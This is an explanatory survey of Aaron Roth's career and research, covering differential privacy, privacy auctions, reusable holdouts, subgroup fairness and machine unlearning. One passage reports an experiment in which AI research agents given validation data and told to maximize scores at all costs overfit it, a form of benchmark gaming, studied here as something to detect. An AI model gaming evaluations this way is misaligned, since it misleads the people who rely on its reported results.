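# Aaron Roth: career and main works, from differential privacy to AI alignment

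## Doctoral and postdoctoral work on privacy and games, 2006 to 2011

Aaron Roth is a theoretical computer scientist and the Henry Salvatori Professor of Computer and Cognitive Science at the University of Pennsylvania. Roth turns social aims such as privacy and fairness into mathematical conditions and designs algorithms that provably meet them. Roth's homepage lists a research scientist post at Resolution and a fall 2026 course on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in the interests of the people who use them.

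Roth earned a BA in computer science and mathematics from Columbia University in May 2006 and a PhD in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University in May 2010, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England from July 2010 to July 2011, according to his online CV (Roth, 2025). His doctoral adviser, Avrim Blum, coauthored one of the papers from which the modern theory of data privacy grew. Blum later shared the Association for Computing Machinery's 2021 Kanellakis Award for that line of work (*Differential Privacy*, 2022). Roth's dissertation, in the same line of work, was titled "New Algorithms for Preserving Differential Privacy", according to an award notice reprinted in *Computer science award* (2023).

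### Privacy as a condition on the analysis

Deleting names from a dataset before publishing it does not reliably protect the people in it, because the rest of a row can still point to one person. A list of the films someone has rated, or of the searches someone has typed, is close to unique, so anyone who knows a few of the entries from elsewhere can find the row and read the rest. Roth's keynote slides *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis* (2017) list the consequences of such releases. AOL faced a class action seeking $5,000 per user and fired its director of research. Netflix faced one seeking $2,000 for each of 2 million subscribers, settled it, and cancelled its second public prediction contest. The third case is more troubling because there were no individual rows to match. The US National Human Genome Research Institute had published genomic data only in pooled form, and it still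 restricted access to that data.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined in 2006, therefore puts its condition on the analysis and leaves the form of the data open. (With Dwork, Roth later wrote a textbook on the subject, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014).) Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs. A randomized algorithm A is ε-differentially private if

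Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

ε is the privacy parameter, and smaller values give more privacy. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on anyone's data, so it is useless. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any output by at most about a tenth of its value. The bound must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one person's record, so it protects people with very unusual records as well as those with typical ones.

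Differential privacy treats learning facts about a population as legitimate and limits only what any one person's record adds. If a differentially private study finds that smoking is associated with lung cancer, a smoker's insurer may well raise the premium, but the study would have reached almost the same finding without that smoker's record.

Randomized response, a survey technique from the middle of the twentieth century, satisfies differential privacy. Researchers devised it because people evade questions whose answers could hurt them, as OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* explains. Suppose a survey asks whether the respondent has ever cheated on taxes. The respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" reports "yes" with probability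 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" reports "yes" with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of reporting "no", so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

No single report proves what that person's true answer is, but the researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If a share p of the population would truthfully say "yes", the expected share of reported "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, which is 1/4 + p/2. A survey in which 40% report "yes" therefore gives an estimate of p = 30%. The randomness makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 if everyone had told the truth.

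### One synthetic dataset for a great many questions

A trusted curator who holds the true records can compute the true answer to a question and add random noise to it, which works better than garbling each record. When the question is what fraction of n records satisfy a condition, one person can change the answer by at most 1/n, so noise of size about 1/(εn) is enough. Privacy losses add up, however. To keep the total loss within ε over k questions, the curator has to add noise of size about k/(εn) to every answer, and once k gets near n the noise is too large for the answers to be useful. All users share this limit on total privacy loss, and after they reach it the curator can never answer another question.

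In *A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy* (2008), Blum, Katrina Ligett and Roth asked whether the curator could instead publish something once that anybody could use to answer an unlimited number of questions. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had proved in 2003 that accurate answers to too many arbitrary questions allow an attacker to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset. Blum, Ligett and Roth got around this by fixing a class of questions in advance, which may be far larger than the dataset. They proved that, if computing time does not matter, the curator can publish a synthetic dataset for such a class. This is a table of invented records on which each question in the class has nearly the same answer as on the real ones.

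As presented in *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy* (Blum, Ligett and Roth, 2013), the algorithm starts from a collection of small candidate datasets, chosen without looking at the real data. It computes each candidate's error, the largest gap between the candidate's answer and the true answer over all questions in the class. Then it draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(−εn · error / 2), and publishes it. Accurate candidates are exponentially more likely to be drawn, but every candidate has some chance. McSherry and Kunal Talwar had introduced this selection method, the exponential mechanism, in 2007.

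The privacy proof is short. Replacing one real record changes each candidate's error by at most 1/n, which changes its weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The algorithm divides each weight by the total weight, which also changes by at most that factor, so no candidate's probability can change by a factor of more than e^ε.

Accuracy is harder to prove because bad candidates vastly outnumber good ones and might together outweigh them. The proof uses an argument from learning theory. If m records are sampled at random from the real dataset, the chance that the sample's answer to any one question is off by more than α is at most 2·exp(−2mα²). For a class C of questions, the chance that at least one answer is off by that much is at most |C| times this bound. The result is below 1 once m is about log|C|/α², so some table of that size answers every question to within α, however large the real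 dataset is. The algorithm never needs to draw this sample, but because a good small table exists, it can consider only small tables. If X is the set of possible records, there are at most |X|^m of these tables. With exponential weights, the good tables can outweigh the bad ones when εnα exceeds a constant times m·log|X|.

That is why the number of questions enters only through its logarithm: it determines how many rows a candidate needs, and nothing else. Putting the pieces together, Blum and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the worst error over the whole class is at most

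α = c · ( (V·log|X| + log(1/δ)) / (εn) )^(1/3),

where c is a constant and V is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of its richness that never exceeds log|C|. With log|C| in place of V, going from a thousand questions to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the bound by about 26%. Independent noise on each answer would grow a thousandfold. The cube root is the weak spot, because halving the error takes eight times as many records.

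Blum and colleagues also showed that some dependence on V is unavoidable, because when a dataset has fewer than V/2 records, no differentially private method can bring the error on the class below a constant that depends on ε. The theorem also requires records to have finitely many possible values. For points on a continuous line, no private release can be accurate in the worst case, even for questions as simple as what fraction of the points lies between two given numbers.

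The method is too slow to run in general because it has to weigh every candidate table. For records with 20 yes/no attributes, there are about a million possible records. Tables that answer a class of 1,000 questions to within 0.1 need roughly 690 rows, and the number of such tables has more than 4,000 digits. Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved in 2011, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can produce accurate private synthetic data in general, even for questions about pairs of attributes. The difficulty comes from requiring the output to be a dataset. There are only about d² such questions for d attributes, and a curator can answer all of them quickly and privately in other formats.

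The 2008 paper already contained a fast algorithm for the special case of ranges of numbers. It uses noisy counts to divide the line into pieces holding roughly equal shares of the data, then fills each piece with the right number of invented points. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a similar division nearly two decades later: researchers know the best achievable error in several settings if they ignore computing time, and the general problem remains hard, but particular kinds of questions, such as the hierarchical counts of the US Census, allow efficient methods. Roth next obtained similar error bounds, with Tim Roughgarden in 2010, for questions that arrive one at a time and must each be answered before the curator sees the next, so that only the questions analysts actually ask reduce accuracy.

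### Games without equilibrium

Roth's other early subject was game theory, the study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A player's utility function gives each outcome a numerical score for how good it is for that player. Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists had used this concept to measure how much selfish behavior worsens the overall outcome. Their measure, the "price of anarchy", compares the best outcome a central planner could arrange with the worst Nash equilibrium.

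Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, doubted that real players reach an equilibrium. Finding one can be computationally intractable, and players with limited information have no particular reason to converge on one. They instead assumed only that players have low regret, meaning that over many rounds each player does nearly as well on average as the best single fixed action would have done in hindsight. Simple learning algorithms achieve this without coordination. Players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so this weaker assumption includes equilibrium play as a special case.

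Their worked example has k souvenir sellers in Paris, who each choose a spot every day, and n tourists, who each buy from the first stand they come across. The planner aims for fairness, measured by the sales of the worst-off seller, and ideally every seller would make n/k sales. If any one seller is removed at an equilibrium, the other k − 1 share all n customers, so at least one of them sells n/(k − 1) or more. The removed seller could stand on the same spot and split that trade, so each seller's equilibrium sales must be at least n/(2k − 2). The ratio of the ideal to this guarantee is (2k − 2)/k, which is 1.8 for ten sellers and approaches 2 as the number of sellers grows.

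The new result is that low-regret sellers get the same guarantee even if play never settles down. Each of them gets it whatever the other sellers do, even if those rivals act at random or out of spite. Equilibrium analysis cannot establish this, because an equilibrium exists only if everyone takes part in it.

The two prices do not match in every game. When players choose among parallel links and the planner cares about the most heavily loaded one, the prices are both 3/2 for two links but differ when there are many. The low-regret price grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of links, far faster than the equilibrium price, because players can cycle through arrangements that are fine for each of them on average but leave some link overloaded every day. Blum and colleagues also note that in some games erratic players can do unlimited damage. Robustness therefore has to be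 proved separately for each game.

### Paying people for their privacy

Roth combined his work on privacy and games during his year at Microsoft. He and Arpita Ghosh, then at Yahoo Research, wrote *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010), which treats privacy as something people can sell. They credit McSherry with suggesting the problem. The paper appeared at a conference on economics and computation in 2011.

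Differential privacy can be linked to game theory by interpreting it in terms of utility. Suppose a person has a utility function over future events, from phone calls during dinner to a refusal of health insurance. If an analysis is ε-differentially private, taking part cannot multiply the probability of any of these events by more than e^ε, so it can change the person's expected utility by at most a fraction of about ε. This bound holds without anyone having to know what the person cares about. It suggests modeling the cost to a person of having their data used as v·ε, where v differs from person to person, and their utility as the payment they receive minus that cost.

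In their model, a data holder such as a hospital has one yes/no fact about each of n people, and an analyst wants to know how many have a "yes". People cannot lie about the fact, because the hospital already has it on file, but they can exaggerate v to get more money. The central theorem establishes how much privacy the analyst must buy under any auction design. For example, to estimate the count among 10,000 people to within 250 two times in three, the analyst must buy at least ε = 0.001 from at least 9,000 of them.

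To see why, suppose more than 1,000 people sold less privacy than that. At least 500 of them have the same answer. Flipping those 500 answers would move the true count by 500 but change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65. The estimate would therefore still be near the old count, and so wrong, more than a third of the time. Polling a small random sample doesn't avoid the problem, because everyone who might have been picked loses some privacy.

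With this theorem, the analyst's problem resembles ordinary procurement, in which the analyst buys the same small quantity of privacy from nearly everyone as cheaply as possible. For an analyst with a fixed budget B, Ghosh and Roth's auction sorts people by their stated v and finds the largest number k for which each of the k cheapest sellers would accept B/k. It counts the "yes" answers among those k, adds (n − k)/2 as an estimate for everyone else, and adds noise of size about n − k. Each seller receives the same price, which is the lower of B/k and the next person's cost. A seller's bid determines only whether they sell, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Among auctions that pay all sellers the same price, this one gives the most accurate estimate possible for the budget, up to a constant factor. A companion auction fixes the accuracy and minimizes the payment.

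This also offered a way to choose ε, a question the privacy literature had mostly left alone. Ghosh and Roth proposed the smallest value the analyst can afford, given what people charge. They pointed out that a researcher who simply sets ε and asks for volunteers gets only people who don't much mind the loss of privacy, and they may not be representative of the population.

They pointed out that the scheme does not protect the bids, which can themselves reveal private information. A person who has just seen an oncologist may ask a much higher price than before, giving away the diagnosis. If the auction must also protect the bids, and v can be arbitrarily large, no auction that covers everyone's costs can produce a useful estimate. Any useful estimate uses up a total ε of at least about 0.29 across the population, so the analyst pays at least 0.29 times the lowest v. But under differential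 privacy, a total payment that is possible under one set of bids must be possible under every other set. Since the bids could always have been higher, no finite payment is allowed. Capping v makes a useful estimate possible again, but people who value their privacy above the cap stay away, and the selection bias returns.

Other researchers soon took up the problem. *Individual Sensitivity Preprocessing for Data Privacy* (2018) cites about a dozen papers on markets for privacy but leaves the details of such markets as an open modeling question. The most questionable assumption is that people charge per unit of ε. *Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints* (2020) drops it and studies owners whose asking price does not fall as the protection improves. If people object more to the use of their data itself than to the expected harm, a buyer who needs only a little privacy from each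 of 9,000 people must still pay each of them the full price.

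## Privacy, reliable data analysis and fairness at Penn, 2011 to 2020

Roth joined the University of Pennsylvania as an assistant professor of computer science in August 2011, received tenure in July 2016 and became a full professor in July 2020, according to his CV. The National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, a grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching, for 2012 to 2017. In 2015 he won a Sloan Research Fellowship, which goes to promising early-career scientists. In 2016 he received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, the US government's highest honor for early-career researchers. He also consulted for Apple and Facebook from 2016.

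His 2014 textbook with Dwork, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, gave the field a shared set of definitions, algorithms and proofs that later papers could cite. One of its algorithms, Sparse Vector, suits a long stream of questions of which only a few have interesting answers. It adds noise to each answer and to a threshold, then reports whether the answer exceeds the threshold. The privacy loss grows with the number of answers above the threshold, regardless of how many fall below it. A year later, Dwork, Roth and four colleagues turned this algorithm into a tool for ordinary statistics. Their privacy proof, in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, takes one paragraph and consists mostly of citations to the textbook's theorems.

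### Using the same test data many times

A pattern in a dataset may reflect only which records happen to be in it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) introduces the problem with a comic strip in which researchers test many colors of jelly bean for a link with acne, and one color passes the usual 5% significance test by luck. With 20 colors and no real links, the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%. Statisticians can correct for 20 tests planned in advance. Correction is much harder in adaptive data analysis, where each test depends on earlier results, because nobody can list all the tests the researcher would have run if the data had come out differently.

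The usual safeguard is to set some records aside as a "holdout" set, explore the rest (the training set), and check the findings on the holdout. This check is reliable once, but if the analyst uses its result to decide what to try next, later findings depend on the holdout records too, and the analyst can overfit by mistaking chance patterns in those records for real ones. Analysts can avoid this by collecting a new holdout set each time, which is expensive, or by registering the whole analysis in advance, which rules out exploration. Vitaly Feldman of IBM had been working on the problem separately from Roth's group, and they began working together after a chance conversation at a workshop, according to IBM Research (2015).

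*The reusable holdout*, published by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues in *Science* in August 2015, describes an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can access the holdout set only through Thresholdout. The analyst submits a function that gives each record a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a model classifies the record correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Thresholdout compares the function's average on the two sets. If the averages differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could already compute. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with fresh noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

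Differential privacy prevents overfitting because it limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. If an analyst chooses a function after seeing ε-differentially private answers about the holdout set, the choice is also ε-differentially private, because nothing the analyst does with the answers can undo the protection. Replacing one holdout record with a new one from the same population therefore changes the probability of choosing any given function by a factor of at most e^ε. The removed record played no part in the choice made after the swap, so for that function it is as good as fresh data. On average, then, the chosen function can score higher on holdout records than on fresh ones by a factor of at most e^ε, or by roughly ε. Researchers already knew that stable algorithms of this kind generalize to new data, but their earlier definitions of stability could fail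 when an analyst ran several stable algorithms in sequence. Differential privacy still holds in that case, with a larger ε.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst selected attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then built a classifier that let the 500 strongest vote. Without Thresholdout, the classifier's accuracy on the holdout set averaged above 63% over 100 runs, because the holdout records had helped choose the attributes. With Thresholdout, the classifier did not overfit the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points, the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had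 a weak real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

Under the theorem behind the method, the required size of the holdout set grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as in Roth's 2008 work on synthetic data, so the analyst can ask exponentially many. The budget for failed checks can grow almost as the square of the number of holdout records. But the constants are large. To answer 10,000 questions to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires more than 8 million holdout records, even with a budget of one. The experiment used far fewer records and a different kind of noise, and Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method works in one simple setting where the guarantee does not apply.

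### The same problem with AI research agents

Machine learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, mostly without such protection, and in theory should have overfitted to them badly. Yet when researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, accepted at NeurIPS 2026, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether this is because successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words.

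The mathematics comes from the 2015 work, which had a second way to control overfitting besides differential privacy. If a description of at most k bits carries everything the final model owes to the test data, only 2^k models could have resulted. For n test examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between measured and true performance is then at most

√( (k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

for all of these models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

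AI agents make this easy to test because a new agent remembers nothing of an earlier run. Bertran and colleagues had one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, search for good models on eight tasks, from census data to image generation, using scores on a validation set. A second agent compressed each successful strategy into a short prompt. A third received only this prompt and the training data, and tried to reproduce the result. With prompts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the third agent came within 5% of the original performance, or exceeded it, at 38 of 41 points where the search had improved. With an empty prompt, it matched only the performance of the first attempt, so the short prompts contained useful information.

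Bertran and colleagues also limited the searching agent's feedback to one bit per submission, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well as or slightly better than agents given full scores. The restriction guarantees a limit on the error because it reduces the number of possible sequences of answers. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, the first of which is automatic, there are about 14 million such sequences. On 5,000 validation examples, that limits the error to 4.7 percentage points, and a sharper bound for classification tasks roughly halves this limit in the best cases.

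The researchers also tested the explanation by giving agents direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximize their validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had never seen. Agents working from 128-token prompts failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short prompt could therefore serve as a warning sign, though this test involved blatant cheating, and subtler overuse of a benchmark may be harder to catch.

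The guarantees are narrower than the experiments suggest. For the short prompts, the bound applies to the reproduced model, not the original. It is also loose, allowing an error of about 20 percentage points with 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples. Both tests also assume that the language model did not memorize the validation data during its own training. Bertran and colleagues argue that the gradual progress of the searches makes this unlikely, but ruling it out would require data collected after the model was trained.

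### Fairness to combinations of groups

From 2016, fairness became a second main subject for Roth, who did much of this work with Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at Penn. Algorithms can treat groups differently without anyone intending it. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine a majority that hires tutors for the SAT college entrance exam, takes it several times and reports the best score, and a minority that does not. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A model trained to minimize overall errors will fit the majority because that group is larger.

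A common remedy is to choose a few groups, such as races and sexes, and require the algorithm to accept each at about the same rate, or to make some type of error equally often in each. Suppose half the applicants are blue and half green, half of each color are women, and a rule accepts only blue men and green women. The rule accepts half of each color and half of each sex, so it passes a check by color or by sex, yet it rejects every blue woman and every green man. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) make the same point with race and gender in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, whose title borrows the term for drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

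They could not simply demand equal treatment of every possible group. The people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a group, so any imperfect classifier would fail. Their condition, subgroup fairness, covers every group that a simple rule can pick out from protected attributes such as race and sex. For each such group g it requires

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ,

where α(g) is the group's share of the population, β(g) is the gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the permitted unfairness. In the example, blue women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so the product is 0.125. Kearns and colleagues define a similar condition for false positives, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime who in fact will not.

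*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) objects that the number of combined groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, leaving too little data on each group to draw reliable conclusions. Kearns and colleagues had anticipated this. With d yes/no attributes there are about 2^d groups, but the number of records needed to estimate the unfairness to all of them at once grows only in proportion to d. However, this works because the condition gives small groups little weight. With γ = 0.005, a group that makes up 1% of the population could have an acceptance rate 50 points below average and still pass. The objection therefore holds for the smallest groups, which often include people who face several kinds of discrimination at once.

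Computing time is the bigger obstacle to checking a classifier. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially as hard as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. In the example, neither color nor sex alone predicts the decisions better than a coin flip, but the guess "everyone but blue women gets in" is right 75% of the time and identifies a mistreated group. Learning theorists had already shown, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can always find such predictors, even very simple ones, so no efficient algorithm can always find the unfairness. However, the equivalence also lets auditors use ordinary machine learning methods, which often solve such prediction problems in practice.

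To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a zero-sum game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Auditor penalizes the largest fairness violation it finds in any group, and the Learner then looks for a classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties. At a Nash equilibrium, the Learner's strategy is a random mixture of classifiers that makes close to the fewest errors possible under the fairness condition. If the Learner uses a low-regret algorithm and both players can solve their learning problems perfectly, average play approaches this equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially. Even then, the number of rounds in the proof is about 100 million for 2,000 records and a tolerance of 0.05. The experiments used a simpler method, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. This method is faster in practice but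 has no such guarantee on the number of rounds.

They tested it on 1,994 US communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Auditor could form groups from 18 attributes, mostly about race. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong 30% of the time. The method produced a range of classifiers, from one with about 21% errors and no measured unfairness to one with about 12% errors and an unfairness of 0.025. Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. Kearns and colleagues measured these results on the same records they used for training, and relied on theory to argue that they would carry over to new data. But with so few records and 122 features, that theory allows errors far larger than 0.025. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find such trade-offs, but not how well they would carry over to other communities.

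The same four researchers tested the algorithm on four real datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). It converged quickly and greatly improved fairness with a mild loss of accuracy. Classifiers trained to be fair only to the broad groups were still substantially unfair to subgroups. Which attributes to protect remains a matter of judgment. Chouldechova and Roth ask, for instance, whether a harmless trait such as clothing style should count when it combines with race. Another team had independently developed multicalibration, a similar requirement for predicted probabilities, which became central to Roth's work after 2020.

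### The case for building social aims into algorithms

Kearns and Roth presented this approach to general readers in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019). According to the summary on Roth's homepage, they argue that laws, regulations and watchdog groups have not kept up with the harm algorithms do, and that part of the answer is to design better algorithms. The designer first has to define the social aim precisely enough for a computer to enforce. For example, "be fair" is too vague, so the designer might require false positives to be equally common in certain groups. The designer then builds this condition into the algorithm, measures how much it reduces accuracy, and leaves people to decide how to trade off accuracy and fairness.

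Exact definitions also show where aims conflict. Chouldechova and Roth explain that, except in trivial cases, no classifier can equalize across groups the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of positive predictions that are correct, so someone has to choose among them. In the crime experiment, Kearns and colleagues say that stakeholders or policymakers should choose the balance between accuracy and fairness. The US Census Bureau faced a similar choice when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, since more privacy meant less accurate statistics, and many users of the data objected. In *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help*, Kearns and Roth expect many more such negotiations. They also write that companies could improve their algorithms without waiting for the law, and that this mainly depends on whether they want to. This argument is weak if the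 companies profit from accuracy and other people bear the harm.

In January 2020 Kearns and Roth spoke at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and called for the regulation of algorithms. Their Brookings policy brief, *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, recommends systematic ways of finding bad behavior by algorithms before it does widespread harm, and rigorous ways of correcting it. Penn Engineering's *At Brookings, the Authors of ‘The Ethical Algorithm’ Call for Greater Regulation* mentions résumé-screening tools biased against the word "women" and a medical algorithm that led to worse outcomes for Black patients. It adds that agencies would have to change considerably to audit algorithms in this way. The subgroup work suggests that agencies could do some of this auditing without access to a company's model. The Auditor needs people's protected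 attributes, the decisions about them and, for error rates, the true outcomes, but not the other data behind the decisions, which may be a trade secret.

The strongest objection to the program is that formal fairness conditions take the data as given, though the institutions that produced the data may be unjust. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, but police arrest every offender in one and only half in the other. An algorithm that perfectly predicts arrests has no false positives in either place, so it satisfies a requirement of equal false positive rates. It still flags twice as many people in the heavily policed neighborhood. If police then patrol where the algorithm predicts crime, they make more arrests there, and the next version is trained on those arrests.

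Roth had acknowledged this problem before the book came out. Chouldechova and Roth write that courts want to predict crime but have data only on arrests, and that there is no reason to expect an algorithm to remove the bias in that data. Kearns said at the Brookings event that replacing biased people with computers does not solve racism, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Government Needs to Step Up and Regulate AI Algorithms* (2020). Chouldechova and Roth propose modeling how the bias gets into the data, for example by adjusting arrest counts for the intensity of policing, and stating the assumptions openly. They concede that these relationships are often unknown and very hard to infer from the data. The loss of accuracy from a correction is visible at once, but seeing its benefit requires judging that the conditions reflected in the data should not be reproduced.

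## Amazon, data deletion and forecasts for many groups, 2020 to 2024

Roth began advising companies in 2016. His clients included Apple, Facebook and the consultancy Keystone Strategy, and he was a scientific adviser to two smaller firms, Leapyear Technologies and Spectrum Labs. All of this work ended in 2020, according to his CV. In July of that year he took a longer-term post as an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Scholars keep their university posts and work for Amazon part-time or during sabbaticals. They may advise business leaders and junior researchers or work on particular technical problems, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars*.

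Roth gave his reasons in an interview that year, Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth discuss the ethics*. He had spent most of his career as a theorist, and he hoped to influence real products and come back with better questions for theory. He also said that fairness papers can fall into the trap of opening with a social problem and then solving a narrow technical one with little connection to the world, and that he was sometimes guilty of this himself. His CV of March 2025 lists the Amazon role as current, but by November 2026 his homepage listed it as a past role and he was at Resolution.

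In July 2021 Roth became a professor of statistics and data science at the Wharton School, Penn's business school. In January 2022 he took up the Henry Salvatori chair, according to Penn Almanac's *SEAS*. In December 2023 the University of Bern awarded him the Hans Sigrist Prize, worth 100,000 Swiss francs, citing work that helps people get the most out of data science while controlling its negative side effects, as Schmucki reported in *Aaron Roth* (2023). Roth told the university that he was not smart enough to solve long-standing problems, so he tried to define new ones. This only partly describes his work in these years, because other researchers had defined his two main subjects, machine unlearning and multicalibration.

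### What Kearns and Roth learned at Amazon

Kearns also became an Amazon Scholar in 2020. He and Roth wrote about their experience at Amazon in *Responsible AI in the wild*, which Amazon Science published in November 2023. They had expected to apply their definitions and algorithms, which turned out to be relevant but only a small part of the work.

Fairness research usually assumes that the data show which group each person belongs to, but a speech transcription service receives only sound. Kearns and Roth thought it might be a bad idea to guess a speaker's race from it, so AWS compared word error rates across accents, which affect transcription directly. This required carefully transcribed recordings of many ordinary speakers, made on different phones and with different background noise. Trained actors would have been quicker to recruit, but they don't talk like most customers. Some speakers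 also reported their own race and gender so that AWS could check those groups too. An outside agency that wanted to audit such a service for subgroup fairness would also find that the data don't show speakers' groups.

Another difficulty was that AWS's customers use its services in conditions AWS has not tested. For example, a hospital might use the transcription service for doctors' notes on a floor where new imaging equipment hums at an unusual frequency. The noise could increase errors, and more so for some accents than for others.

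Kearns and Roth also found that scientists, journalists and nonprofits were testing AI services on their own and publishing the failures, sometimes including Amazon's. They wanted a less adversarial relationship with these testers, modeled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to people who report security flaws. The article, published on Amazon's own website, is a useful account of how the job changed the two researchers' agenda, but readers cannot use it to judge how fair the products were because it gives no error rates for any service.

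### Removing one person's data from a trained model

Privacy laws in Europe and California have led more people to ask companies to delete their data. A model trained on a person's data can still reveal information about them after the company erases that data from its database. In draft guidance from 2020, Britain's data protection regulator said that a company might have to retrain or delete such a model. Retraining a large model after every request takes a lot of time and money. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative in which the company updates the existing model to match one trained without that person's data.

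Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, used a definition that other researchers had adapted from differential privacy. Let U be the model a company publishes after an update, and R the model it would have published after retraining from scratch on the remaining data. Both are random, because the company adds noise. The update counts as unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

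Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^α · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. If α and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell which of the two the company did.

Their method works for convex models, such as linear and logistic regression, where training moves in small steps toward a point of lowest error and cannot get stuck elsewhere. Removing one record out of many barely moves that point, so a few more steps from the old model get close to the new point of lowest error. The company then publishes the model with enough random noise added to hide the remaining distance.

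Suppose a deletion moves the lowest point by at most s, and each step halves the distance to it. The company takes five steps per deletion and starts within s/31 of the lowest point. The next deletion can increase the distance to at most 32s/31, and five halvings bring it back to s/31 or less, so the error does not build up no matter how many people ask for deletion. With earlier methods, updates became slower or less accurate as requests accumulated.

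Compared with retraining to the same accuracy, however, the company avoids only a modest number of passes through the data, which grows with the logarithm of the number of records. In the basic version, the company also keeps a noiseless copy of the model for the next update. That copy can still contain traces of deleted data, so people have to trust the company to keep it secret. The company can do without the secret copy if the error rises steeply enough in every direction around its lowest point. For other convex models, the researchers found no way to avoid keeping one.

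### When people delete because of what the model shows

Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, so deletion needs a different approach. In SISA, a method from another group, the company splits its data at random into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the models whose parts contained that person's data. The result has exactly the same probability distribution as full retraining, provided that the deletion requests are independent of how the data were split.

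In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Gupta, Jung and colleagues pointed out that this condition is unrealistic, since people may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals. For example, if security researchers show that an attack can identify certain people in the training data, many of those people will request deletion at once.

An example shows how the guarantee then fails. Suppose a dataset contains every record twice, and the company splits it at random into three parts and trains a model on each. Each model predicts correctly only for records in its own part, and the vote is right only if two models predict correctly. The two copies of a record land in different parts with probability 2/3, so the vote is right for about two thirds of the records. Now suppose everyone whose record the vote gets right asks for deletion. Both copies of each remaining record are in the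 same part, so only one model predicts correctly and the vote is always wrong. Full retraining on a new random split would get about two thirds right again, so the two outcomes are easy to tell apart.

The deletion requests undermined the guarantee because the published predictions had revealed how the company split the data. Gupta and colleagues therefore apply differential privacy to the random split, rather than to people's records as is usual. The company adds noise to the vote so that each prediction reveals very little about the split. However people respond to the predictions, their requests are then almost independent of the split, so the original guarantee holds with slightly larger values of α and δ.

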